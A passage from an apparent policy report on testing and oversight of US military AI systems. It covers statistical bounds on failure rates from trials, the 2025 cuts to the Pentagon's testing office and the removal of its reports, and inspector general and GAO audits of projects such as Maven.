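The manual has two gaps. It leaves the pass mark to each program's own requirements, so a model that is wrong one time in ten could pass if the requirements allowed it. Its explanation of system safety mentions harm to users, equipment and other systems, but not to bystanders. The directive fills the second gap only for weapons, by requiring tests to address unintended engagements.

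It is also unclear how well the services can carry out these rules. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) examined the Air Force, which has 75 years of experience in rigorous testing. The study found that the service lacked the processes and infrastructure to test AI with nearly the rigor it demands for other weapons, Federal News Network reported. The Academies' recommendations included immediate and sustained investment in testing, according to *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (Blatt, 2023). The manual came out more than a year later, but in March 2026 DOT&E was still asking for better simulated ranges for autonomous systems and for people with the software and data skills to quantify the risks of AI.

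### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the munition attacks thirty targets in an operational test and never attacks the wrong thing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that any one trial goes well is 1 − p. The chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

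(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a weapon makes no targeting errors in thirty trials, testers still cannot rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, an error rate as high as 9.5 percent. For larger numbers of trials, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of trials.

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
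| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

These numbers apply only if no trial fails. With one failure, the testers would need 473 trials in total, not 299, to rule out a failure rate of 1 percent.

Small tests are also easier to pass. A munition that attacks the wrong target 5 percent of the time has about a one in five chance of getting through 30 trials without a mistake. One that does so only 0.5 percent of the time has about a 78 percent chance of making at least one mistake in 299 trials. A program manager who wants a clean result therefore has a reason to prefer a small test, even if the weapon is fairly good.

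The table also understates the uncertainty in most real tests, because testers need to know how a system performs in each important condition. If they divide thirty trials equally among desert, forest, snow, fog, darkness and jamming, each condition gets five. Five trials in snow without a failure are consistent with a failure rate there of up to 45 percent.

Trials must also be independent. Three hundred pictures of tanks might come from only ten flights, and the pictures from one flight share the same light, angle and camera. In the extreme case, the model gets either all or none of each flight's pictures right, so the testers effectively have only ten trials, and the upper bound is 26 percent.

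Whether a 1 percent failure rate is good enough depends on how much the military uses the system. At that rate, decision-support software that proposes 300 targets a day would get three of them wrong.

The Army is not going to fire 2,995 munitions to test one model, but it can easily run the model on 2,995 stored pictures. Evidence for very low failure rates will therefore mostly come from stored data and simulation, with a smaller number of live trials to check that the simulation is accurate. DOT&E roughly agrees. It considers live testing of every combat scenario infeasible, but insists on statistically comparing simulations with physical tests.

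### When the battlefield or the model changes

The upper bound applies only if future uses resemble the trials. Suppose the munition's model passes 299 trials in the desert, and a unit then uses it in snow a tenth of the time. If the model misses 70 percent of tanks in snow, as Maven's software reportedly did, and we count each miss as a failure, the overall failure rate could be about 8 percent, even though the desert results were accurate.

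In 2021, the Air Force tested a target-recognition program that performed well in perfect conditions, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. After the viewing angle changed, the program was mostly wrong but still reported 90 percent confidence, Air Force Times reports. An operator who relied on the confidence score would have had no warning of the errors.

A model can also become less reliable when the mix of objects changes, even if the images look the same. Suppose the tank-finding model detects 90 percent of tanks and wrongly flags 1 percent of other vehicles. On a test range where half the vehicles are tanks, about 99 percent of its alerts are correct. In a region with 100 tanks among 10,000 vehicles, it finds 90 tanks and flags 99 other vehicles, so more than half of its alerts are wrong. Yet its accuracy there (the share of all vehicles it labels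 correctly) is about 99 percent. Test plans should therefore report accuracy, precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and recall (the share of tanks found), as the manual requires.

Enemies make the problem worse because they do not choose conditions at random. If a model fails on one kind of netting in a thousand, an enemy who discovers this will buy that netting. A failure rate of 0.1 percent on the test range could then rise to nearly 100 percent against that enemy.

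The bound also applies only to the version tested. Strictly speaking, a retrained model is untested. Training a model twice on the same data can produce two different models, and compressing one to fit on a drone's small computer can change its behavior, so the manual has testers consider both effects. If the model were updated monthly and each update required 299 new trials, testers would need to run almost 3,600 trials a year.

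Testers can save effort by running every new version on the same stored pictures. But if the developers learn the score each time and adjust the model to raise it, the model slowly becomes fitted to the hidden test. The manual suggests growing the independent dataset over time, which helps only if someone keeps collecting realistic new examples.

### Tests with published results

The public record contains few tests of military AI with a clear design and numerical results. The Air Force's 2025 experiments with decision-support tools, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), are among the better documented.

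In the second experiment, DASH 2, six industry teams and one military team had two weeks to build software that matches available weapons to targets. Evaluators compared crews working alone with crews using the tools. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two of the vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour and matched human accuracy. In one case, a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to over 90 percent.

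For predicting how the software would handle a new problem, the six thousand solutions amount to a sample closer to 20, because one error in how the tool interprets a problem may make hundreds of its solutions to that problem wrong. By the formula above, even a tool that solved all 20 problems perfectly could fail on up to 14 percent of new ones.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports Major General Robert Claude's account that AI tools wrote ten plans in about eight seconds and human staff wrote three in about 16 minutes, but that not all of the AI's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes one of Claude's examples, a plan that assigned an infrared-guided weapon without taking cloudy weather into account. A busy officer could easily approve a plan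 like that. Claude attributed the errors to the two-week schedule and expected a real program to take longer.

DASH 3 followed in September 2025, with seven teams and American, Canadian and British operators. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an Air Force account, reports that people working without the tools typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their options were viable. The software took less than a minute, and the best software produced options that were 97 percent viable. If these numbers are right, a tool that makes mistakes could still be a big improvement on people who make more of them.

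It is hard to know how reliable the 97 percent figure is. It is the score of the best software, and the top score among several competitors tends to overstate the winner's performance. Henley does not give the number of plans or say who judged them. If one plan out of 33 was bad, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 percent, while 30 bad plans out of 1,000 would put that upper limit at about 4 percent. Because of limits in the simulation, people also added weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. DASH 3 may therefore not have tested whether the tools had stopped sending infrared weapons into clouds.

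Less is public about AI that controls an aircraft or a weapon. In September 2023, the Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 controlled by AI, against a human pilot in a mock dogfight. People aboard the X-62A could take over. The military called the test a success but did not say which side had won, according to GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone* (2024). The software learns in a simulator before it flies, and the flight data then goes back into the simulator (Fortune, 2024). This is a sensible way to find out where a simulator is wrong. But outsiders cannot estimate a failure rate without knowing how many flights there were and how often the people aboard had to take over.

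A prominent claim about Maven's performance is that an Army corps used it to do with 20 people the work that had taken 2,000 in 2003, according to *Beyond Targeting*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The comparison doesn't measure how many of the targets were wrong. There appear to be no public test results that give the number of trials, the number of failures and the conditions for American weapons that use AI to select their own targets.

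### How secrecy changes the test

Secrecy affects the test itself as well as what outsiders learn about it. To test the munition against a foreign jammer, for example, testers need to know how the jammer works, and intelligence agencies may restrict that information to protect their sources. Even testers with access may have few threat models to use. According to DOT&E, intelligence agencies had validated only two for operational testing of recent Navy programs for electronic warfare on ships. The military also avoids showing some capabilities on open ranges for security reasons.

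Clearance rules also shrink the pool of testers. Few people understand both machine learning and weapons testing, and fewer still have the right clearance and a need to know. Recent staff cuts have made this shortage worse. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) describes a GAO review that found some DOT&E staff now cover areas outside their expertise.

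Secrecy can also waste trials. Suppose ten programs use the same tank-finding model, and each runs thirty trials under similar conditions without a failure. Together, the 300 trials would show that the failure rate is probably below 1 percent. If access rules prevent the programs from sharing results, each can conclude only that the rate is probably below 9.5 percent. Arguably worse, a failure in one program might never be reported to the other nine.

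Finally, no outside laboratory can repeat the test. In open research, another team could run the model on its own pictures and discover, for example, that the 300 original pictures had come from ten flights. For a classified system, only someone inside the government can catch that mistake. (Some secrecy is good for the test, of course. The independent dataset works because the developers cannot see it.)

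A classified test can be much more realistic than an open one. Testers can use real satellite imagery, the best intelligence on enemy radars, and tactics the military would never show in public. DOT&E wants the Joint Simulation Environment, a military simulator, to represent the first night of a war against a major power, partly because security prevents such a test on an open range. DASH's organizers, by contrast, kept its classification low so that allies could take part, and held it at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Thirty classified trials against accurate copies of enemy jammers give the people allowed to see them better evidence than thirty open trials against generic ones.

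Realism is a strong argument for testing in secret, but a much weaker one for keeping every detail secret afterwards. It depends on accurate intelligence and an accurate simulation, and outsiders have to take both on trust. Publishing the failure rate in snow could help an enemy, but disclosing the total number of independent trials, and whether the testers repeated them after the last update, would give away much less. Outsiders could then work out how low a failure rate the test could have shown.

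## The Pentagon's testing office and what it may publish

The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, could publish those numbers. The law gives it access to test data for the weapons it oversees and requires it to send Congress an unclassified report on those weapons every year. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of its staff in 2025, and in July 2026 the office took 25 years of annual reports off its public website.

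### What Congress created in 1983

Congress set up the office after several weapons reached troops with serious faults. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* gives the example of the M16 rifle, which the military rushed to Vietnam without fixing known problems with jamming and ammunition, and soldiers died with jammed rifles in their hands. The Bradley Fighting Vehicle, an armored troop carrier, was far into development before the Army had a full test program for it. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that in 1986 Congress also put the office in charge of live-fire tests, following allegations that the Army had deceived legislators about how well the Bradley performed. In these tests, the military fires real weapons at a vehicle to see what happens to it and its crew.

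The president appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent. Section 139 of Title 10, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, requires the president to choose the director only on fitness for the job. A president who removes the director must give both chambers of Congress the reasons. The director advises the secretary of defense and also reports directly to Congress, so legislators can learn of a bad test result even if the secretary would rather ignore it.

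By law, the military departments must report their test results to the director, let the office's observers attend tests on request, and hand over records, data and information about simulations, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Title 10, §139*. The director's role in developmental testing is only advisory. Under a separate section of the code, a major program may not go beyond low-rate production (the first small batches) until it has completed initial operational testing.

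CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* describes this last rule as a sign-off that every weapon needs before full production. But officials told CNN that the office has no enforcement mechanism and cannot legally shut anything down. The law requires only that the test be completed, so the Pentagon can buy a weapon that DOT&E has judged ineffective.

The production rule also works poorly for AI. A company might take years to go from fifty munitions to five thousand, but it can copy a new version of the tank-finding model onto all of them in an afternoon. If the company retrains the model after full production begins, the rule gives DOT&E no leverage.

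Much of the director's influence therefore comes from the annual report, which the law requires by January 31. If the report is classified or contains controlled unclassified information (CUI), the director must send Congress, at the same time, a version that is "unclassified and does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". For the loitering munition, the restricted report might give the model's error rate against a particular kind of netting, while the unclassified version might include only the finding that the munition did not meet its requirements against camouflaged targets.

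### The 2025 reorganization

Hegseth signed the order to shrink the office on May 27, 2025. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited it to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, put its senior executives on leave, and gave officials seven days to end all contractor support. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. He expected to save more than $300 million a year, roughly four-fifths of the office's fiscal 2025 budget, which CBS News put at about $377 million.

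Much of that money had gone to outside researchers, especially the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research center that works for the Pentagon. IDA analyzed tests for DOT&E and managed its central collection of test data. In early June the institute's president, the retired general Norton Schwartz, told staff that the Pentagon had terminated all of IDA's tasks for the office. After 60 days DOT&E could ask for contractors again, but the deputy secretary would review any request.

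There was a reasonable case for some cuts. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office was valuable but burdensome, that its scope had grown, and that "scaling it back might make some sense" (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, 2025). Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, opposed the cuts but agreed that the office did many things the law did not spell out. One was outreach on new testing technologies, which the services lacked the staff to do themselves. This outreach may be one of the worst losses for AI, because methods for testing AI are still immature.

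Robert Behler, who led DOT&E during the first Trump administration, doubted that 30 people could do everything the law requires, especially the annual report, which ran to 498 pages for 2024. The office did publish a report for fiscal 2025, dated March 2026. That counts somewhat against his prediction, although a small staff can also produce a long report by examining each program less closely. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, objected for a different reason. Program managers and a weapon's builders may not admit that they tested it badly, so he thinks someone else has to check.

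People also disagree about the motive. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) reported that the cuts were at least partly triggered by DOT&E's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the administration's missile defense project. The Pentagon told CNN that Golden Dome had nothing to do with the cuts. Publishing the internal review would help settle this. Even Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, questioned the decision, which he said would amount to "a reversal of congressional policy".

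### What GAO found a year later

From January to June 2026, GAO examined the results at the Senate Armed Services Committee's request. For *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), GAO compared staffing records from before and after the order, studied documents from IDA, and interviewed officials at DOT&E, the deputy secretary's office and the Pentagon's personnel service.

The order cut the office's authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30. Staffing later rose to 45 posts, but GAO's breakdown shows that the recovery was very uneven across units.

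| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The land warfare unit, which would probably oversee the Army's loitering munition, has recovered only one of the 15 posts it lost. The office also abolished a directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

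The May 2025 column adds up to 89, not 126, perhaps because it omits some of the abolished units. Press figures for the earlier staff vary even more, mostly because reporters counted different things. Breaking Defense reported that only 106 of the 126 authorized posts were filled. CBS News counted 118 civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a drop from about 94 people to 46, a figure that includes the 15 in uniform. The same order can therefore look like a cut of half or three-quarters. None of these figures includes the 100 to 200 contractors.

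The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had ranged from 237 to 266 between fiscal 2021 and fiscal 2024. Other counts differ, probably because the office revises the list during the year. Some programs left for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation, a merger or the end of testing, and others left because DOT&E decided that oversight was no longer necessary. The Army's new XM7 rifle lost operational test oversight, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*, even though failures of an earlier rifle were among the reasons Congress created the office.

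The office's staff shrank proportionally more than its list of programs. Before the cuts, there were about two programs for each authorized civilian post. With 173 programs, there were almost six per post at the low point and nearly four after the partial recovery. These ratios understate the change because the office had also lost its contractors.

When IDA's work stopped, DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programs, lost access to central test data for about two months. Many were taking over programs from departed colleagues at the time, some in fields they did not know well. The office also lost secure workspace, which made classified programs harder to oversee.

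DOT&E also oversees few programs in the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for developing and fielding weapons. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them, but as of February 2026 its list included only 15 of roughly 110. Action officers worried that the services could use the route to avoid operational testing. A drone built around a frequently updated AI model seems well suited to this route.

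The counts of posts and programs are reliable because they come from DOT&E's own records. GAO based its conclusions about the cuts' effects largely on interviews with action officers, who know the work best but have an interest in a larger office. GAO did not confirm any case of troops receiving a faulty weapon because of the cuts. It may be too early for such a case to appear, and the public might never hear of one involving a classified weapon.

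### Must DOT&E oversee classified programs?

GAO made no formal recommendations but raised several matters for Congress to consider. One is whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee, "in some form", classified programs and others that are not major defense acquisition programs.

The gap exists because section 4201 of Title 10, which defines that category, excludes any program that the secretary of defense determines to be a "highly sensitive classified program", whatever it costs. The director, who works for the secretary, can still bring such a program under oversight, because section 139, in the official text on GovInfo, also covers programs that the director designates as major.

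Suppose the tank-finding model belongs to a special access program on the fast acquisition route. Before DOT&E could check its testing, the director would have to learn that the program existed and choose to add it to the oversight list. DOT&E would then need an action officer who understands machine learning, permission to add that officer to the program's access list, and a desk in a secure room. An explicit requirement would remove the director's discretion and give the program less excuse for keeping the office uninformed. DOT&E would still need the officer and the desk, which is perhaps why GAO also asked whether it needs more secure workspace.

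The Pentagon could object that every extra person with access makes a leak more likely, and that a new duty would stretch a small staff further. The words "in some form" could allow a compromise in which one cleared officer reads the service's finished test report. This would take much less work than full oversight, but it would be much weaker because the officer would not approve the test plan beforehand, when they could still demand more trials. If the service tried the munition five times in snow, the officer could only object afterwards.

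Outsiders would also have trouble telling whether the office was obeying such a law, since a public list cannot name a program whose existence is secret. The office could instead publish how many classified programs it oversees and how many it has decided not to oversee. If Congress thinks even those totals are too sensitive, the office could give them to the defense committees in private.

### A law to fund the office and a request to cut it

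Congress responded to the reorganization in the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act. Section 904 requires the secretary to request enough money each year for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. It also calls for resources to hire federally funded research centers like IDA, whose work Hegseth had ended. But for fiscal 2027, the administration asked Congress to cut DOT&E's budget by two-thirds while requesting $1.5 trillion for the whole Pentagon. The office cost $377 million in 2025, which is about 0.025 percent of that request.

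In an August 12 letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats on the armed services committees, argue that GAO's audit shows the Pentagon is not meeting the new requirements (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They are probably right about the law's purpose, but Section 904 requires a "sufficient" request, and according to Hegseth's memo, an internal study recommended the staff of 30 for the office's core legal function. If so, the Pentagon could argue that a small request is sufficient.

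The Pentagon has not made its analysis easy to check. Congress gave DOT&E 60 days from the fiscal 2026 appropriations act to report on how the reorganization had affected testing, and by May the office had missed the deadline. The Senate committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill would give the office more work on autonomous weapons, while the budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

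### How the reports left the public website

The Pentagon has long been ambivalent about publishing these reports. At one time it kept the annual report off its public website, although anyone could get a printed copy. Tom Christie, who led the office from 2001 to 2005, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was, "why advertise that our weapons don't work". Christie wanted the reports online and pointed out that the law already allowed separate classified and unclassified versions.

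In 2021, under the Biden administration, the office prepared one edition of its annual report with controlled unclassified information for officials and legislators, and a less detailed edition for everyone else. Warren objected in a letter to then-Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, as Defense Daily's *Warren Criticizes Pentagon's Decision To Limit Details In Public Report* describes. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Pentagon gave up the effort after a public backlash.

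On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to every annual report since 2000. Its director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which summarizes a Bloomberg story. The Pentagon said it had moved the reports to a secure network that requires a Common Access Card, the identity card of military personnel, defense employees and some contractors. The office also put its current oversight list behind the card requirement, though it had released a version to the public as late as May.

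The removal was incomplete. On August 17, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that anyone who knew the files' addresses could still open them on the public site, and it made its own archive of them.

In their August letter, Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports at once and to answer 26 questions by August 26. The questions included what analysis the removal was based on and how the lack of an explicit legal requirement affects oversight of classified programs. No reply appears to have become public by early December, and the Pentagon does not appear to have restored the links.

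POGO argues that the removal appears to violate federal law. Section 139 alone would not prove this, because it requires the director to send an open version to Congress but does not mention a website. POGO's stronger argument relies on a second statute, which requires the Pentagon to post on a publicly accessible site the reports that it must by law send to Congress. The Pentagon's statement that only authorized personnel could read the old files would contradict a defense that they were still online.

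The public lost another source at about the same time. In July the Pentagon told GAO that GAO's entire annual report on the F-35 fighter was CUI and blocked its release, according to POGO's *The Bunker* (2026). Nothing similar had happened in two decades of these reports.

### Should the findings be public?

The Pentagon argues that the reports should be withheld because adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". The worry has some basis. Suppose ten weapons use the same tank-finding model, and the public report on each mentions a mild problem in poor weather. No single report would help an enemy much, but someone who connected all ten could guess that the model fails in snow and that all the weapons share the fault. A person might need weeks to find such a pattern in 25 years of reports, while a current AI model could search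 them in minutes.

The argument is much stronger for future reports than for old ones. Any serious adversary would have saved copies years ago, and any that hadn't could still download the files in August. The removal mainly inconvenienced people with less reason to keep an archive, such as legislators' staff, reporters and academics.

It also covered far more than the argument supports. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report has chapters on missiles and fighter jets, but also on trucks, medical records and the Army's personnel and pay system. Some facts about a pay system could help a hacker, but it is harder to see how telling the public that soldiers found the system confusing would endanger the military.

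The testing office could be more careful by checking, before publication, for details that are dangerous in combination. It could give the draft and earlier reports to an AI model on a secure network, ask what an adversary could infer from them, and delete the details that allow it. This would not catch everything, since an adversary may have better tools or additional secrets. But it would address the danger the Pentagon describes, and the law already requires an open version.

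The case for publishing is that DOT&E cannot stop a program, so its influence depends on publicity. As LaPlante told Air & Space Forces Magazine, reporters write about the annual report, and legislators then take notice. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, says that Congress has much less information without public reports. He probably overstates the loss, since Congress can still receive the restricted ones. The larger loss is probably in how legislators can use the information. A senator who reads restricted findings about the loitering munition cannot freely quote them at a public hearing or send them to the computer vision professor to ask whether the test made sense.

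Publication matters most when a program has a reason to hide bad news. GAO's October 2026 survey found that military AI projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). A manager who expects voters and reporters to read about a failed test has more reason to fix the system first.

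The Pentagon removed good results along with bad ones, so the removal doesn't prove that American weapons are bad. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, claimed too much when he told Responsible Statecraft that hiding the reports was "proof positive" that the weapons are "garbage". Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, complained that the reports had already become too vague to show which weapons worked. If so, the public lost less in July than it seems, but an enemy is also unlikely to learn much from vague reports.

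For the loitering munition, DOT&E should keep secret the kind of netting that fools the model, the angle at which it misses tanks and the frequency that jams it, at least until the developers have fixed these faults. An enemy could gain much less from learning that soldiers found the controls confusing, that the contractor refused to hand over data, or that the program skipped the test DOT&E wanted. It is harder to decide whether to publish an overall verdict of "not effective". The verdict could encourage an enemy, but it also gives Congress a reason not to buy five thousand more, and the office published such verdicts for decades.

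The next annual report is due by January 31, 2027. A defense official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not clarify whether future reports would appear only on the secure network.

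## Audits by inspectors general and the GAO

The Pentagon's inspector general has examined the department's AI work since at least 2019, and GAO since at least 2022. Both have mostly relied on records and interviews. GAO, for example, compared staffing records and interviewed officials to find out how far the testing office had shrunk. Both auditors have broad legal rights to see secret material, and neither builds or buys weapons. But their published reports are mostly about plans, contracts, staffing and paperwork, and none appears to give an error rate for a military model.

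### How an audit works

Suppose auditors pick the tank-finding model. They first need criteria, meaning written standards to compare the program with. One could be the testing manual's rule that the testers' independent dataset must be new to the developers. The auditors ask the program office for records of the training and test datasets, interview the testers, and find that 60 of the 300 test pictures were also in the training data. They look for a cause (perhaps the contract never required the company to label its pictures) and an effect (the test score is probably too high). Then they recommend that the program build a new test dataset and repeat the test.

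The program office sees a draft of the audit report and can dispute it before publication. In the Pentagon inspector general's reports, a recommendation counts as "resolved" once managers agree to a fix and "closed" once auditors verify that it was made. Auditors can't force anyone to act, so follow-up can take years. In a review of the Pentagon's AI workforce, GAO recommended a timeline for identifying which employees belong to it. The department partly agreed, and in August 2024 it promised to label the relevant jobs by September 2026. A year after the promise, it had given GAO no further information.

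Audits rarely examine a model's behavior directly, for two reasons. First, neither Directive 3000.09 nor the testing manual sets a pass mark, so an auditor can report that a required test never happened but has no general standard for calling a 2 percent error rate too high. Second, existing audit staff can read documents and interview people, but to run the model themselves, auditors would need a copy of it, an accredited computer, labeled secret imagery and engineers with clearances.

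GAO uses a framework of key practices for AI to audit federal agencies. OrangeSlices' *GAO* reproduces the summary of one such audit, of an AI tool for detecting personal information in the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity work. The department had fully implemented four of 11 practices and partly implemented five. It had not documented where its data came from or assessed whether the data was reliable, which were the remaining two. The lack of data checks is a good reason to distrust the tool, but these results rate the department's procedures and don't show how often the tool misses personal information.

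Procedural checks can catch serious technical mistakes. For example, an auditor who has never trained a model can spot duplicate pictures. But a team can complete every form and still deploy a bad model, because the forms don't record how the model performs in conditions such as snow.

### The inspector general's access and the secretary's veto

Under the Inspector General Act, the Pentagon's inspector general may see the people and materials that the office decides it needs. *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), a memo from the Department of War Office of Inspector General (DoW OIG), cites this right. The office has used that secondary name since September 2025, and older reports carry the name DoD OIG. The inspector general's office thus judges its own need to know, whereas the professor in the first section would depend on the judgment of whoever held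 the test results.

The office can also subpoena documents from companies. This matters for AI because the contractor may hold training records that the program office never received.

The act has a large exception for secret work. The secretary of defense has authority over any audit that requires information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, certain criminal investigations, or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The secretary may forbid the inspector general to begin, continue or finish such an audit, or to issue a subpoena, after determining that national security interests require it. The inspector general must then notify committees of Congress within 30 days, and the secretary has another 30 days to send them the reasons.

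An audit of the tank-finding model would probably fall under the exception on two grounds, since the model was trained on satellite intelligence and a unit plans to use it in a particular operation. The same is true of most AI that helps choose targets. The notice to Congress is therefore the main protection. It is fairly good, because a secretary who stops an audit has to explain the decision to legislators who may be hostile. But the act does not require anyone to tell the public. An inspector general who expects a veto might also choose an easier subject, and Congress would not be notified of that.

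### The inspector general's AI reports

The earliest publicly known of these reports is DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*, from November 2019. Its web page gives the title, a project number, a notice that the report is classified, and directions for requesting it under the Freedom of Information Act.

The next report, DoD OIG's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020), was much more open. Auditors examined how far the Pentagon had come in setting rules for AI and whether it was protecting AI data and technology from cyber threats. They had planned to look for gaps in the governance, protection and ownership of the whole AI portfolio. They changed the objective after learning at the start how much the department had yet to develop, according to StratML's document of the same title,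 which reproduces the recommendations.

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the CDAO's predecessor, had taken some steps toward standards. But it missed a March 2020 deadline for releasing a governance framework, according to C4ISRNET's *Watchdog finds the Pentagon needs to improve artificial intelligence project management* (2020). The center still planned to release one, but the new date is blacked out in the published report, though it seems unlikely to help an enemy. The auditors told the center to settle on a standard definition of AI, improve data sharing and find a way to track AI programs accurately.

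Four parts of the department and two contractors had applied security controls inconsistently, according to ExecutiveGov's *DoD IG*. The auditors recommended that the services' chief information officers correct weaknesses at facilities that manage AI projects, including by monitoring networks for unusual activity and securing data centers, server racks and their keys. These weaknesses matter for safety as well as secrecy, because someone who can reach the server holding the tank-finding model's training data may be able to corrupt that data.

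In January 2022 the office published a second report on Maven, this time with redactions. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examined whether two Army organizations and the Maven team had monitored the project's contracts as federal purchasing rules require. According to C4ISRNET, there were four contracts and one cooperative agreement, and ECS Federal held three of the contracts. MeriTalk reports that the Army organizations and the Maven team had followed the rules but had not documented how they did it, so new staff might not be able to repeat the process. The evaluators made two recommendations, and officials acted on them.

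For the 2022 report, the inspector general evaluated whether the government supervised Maven's contractors properly, and found only a documentation problem. Readers could easily mistake this for a review of Maven itself. The software could still miss most tanks in snow even if the company delivered every item on time to a well-organized contracting officer.

Two other evaluations concerned AI in intelligence. In one, the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) worked together on the NSA's use of AI in signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. The other, a classified report from August 2023, covered the defense intelligence agencies' use of "human language technology", software that transcribes, translates and searches speech and text. Both subjects matter for safety because a mistranslated sentence can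 put the wrong person on a target list. The public can learn almost nothing from either evaluation about whether such mistakes happen.

### The 2024 evaluation of the Pentagon's AI office

The DoD inspector general's most informative public report on AI is *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024). The evaluators set out to assess how well the CDAO develops strategy and policy and how well it buys and develops AI products. After finding the policy work badly behind, they dropped the second question, which would have brought them much closer to actual models. They said they would consider evaluating the products later.

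The auditors found that three documents were overdue. The Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy required an implementation plan, which was still a draft in June 2024. The deputy secretary had set a deadline of June 1, 2022, for a charter defining the CDAO's job. Two years later, the charter and the detailed instruction that would accompany it were also still drafts. Officials blamed the coordination required across the department and a shortage of people to publish policies.

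The delay had practical effects. The CDAO and the Pentagon's chief information officer disagreed about which of them was responsible for "digital infrastructure", a term they understood differently. The CDAO had absorbed four older organizations in 2022, but more than 60 official documents still named one of the four as their owner. The new drafts would have replaced or canceled only six of those documents. An engineer looking up where to report a fault in a shared model could have been directed to an office that no longer existed.

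The CDAO disputed part of this, replying that it had implementation guidance and was already following it. It also proposed that the report blame the department's separate internal organizations for uneven use of AI. The evaluators refused because they had no evidence for this, which is a good sign of independence. They accepted the guidance and closed that recommendation once they had a final copy. The CDAO wrote in its letter that it sent out the guidance in March 2023, eight months before the strategy that the guidance implements. This is probably a typing error, since GAO dates the guidance to March 2024.

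The evaluators' methods appendix lists policy documents, meeting records, and interviews in four headquarters offices, which are reasonable sources for a question about overdue policies. It does not list any developers, testers, contractors or troops. Very little of the published version is blacked out, mostly contact details, perhaps because almost nothing in it was secret.

### Follow-up and a classified report on Maven

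In September 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general and the inspector general of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite imagery, began a joint evaluation of Maven. According to DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024), they wanted to know how effectively the NGA had integrated Maven into its operations and fielded it to the military. Of all the questions the Pentagon inspector general's office has announced, this is probably the closest to whether the model works. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop for *Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA's Maven integration* that the Pentagon's inspector general had started the project without an outside request.

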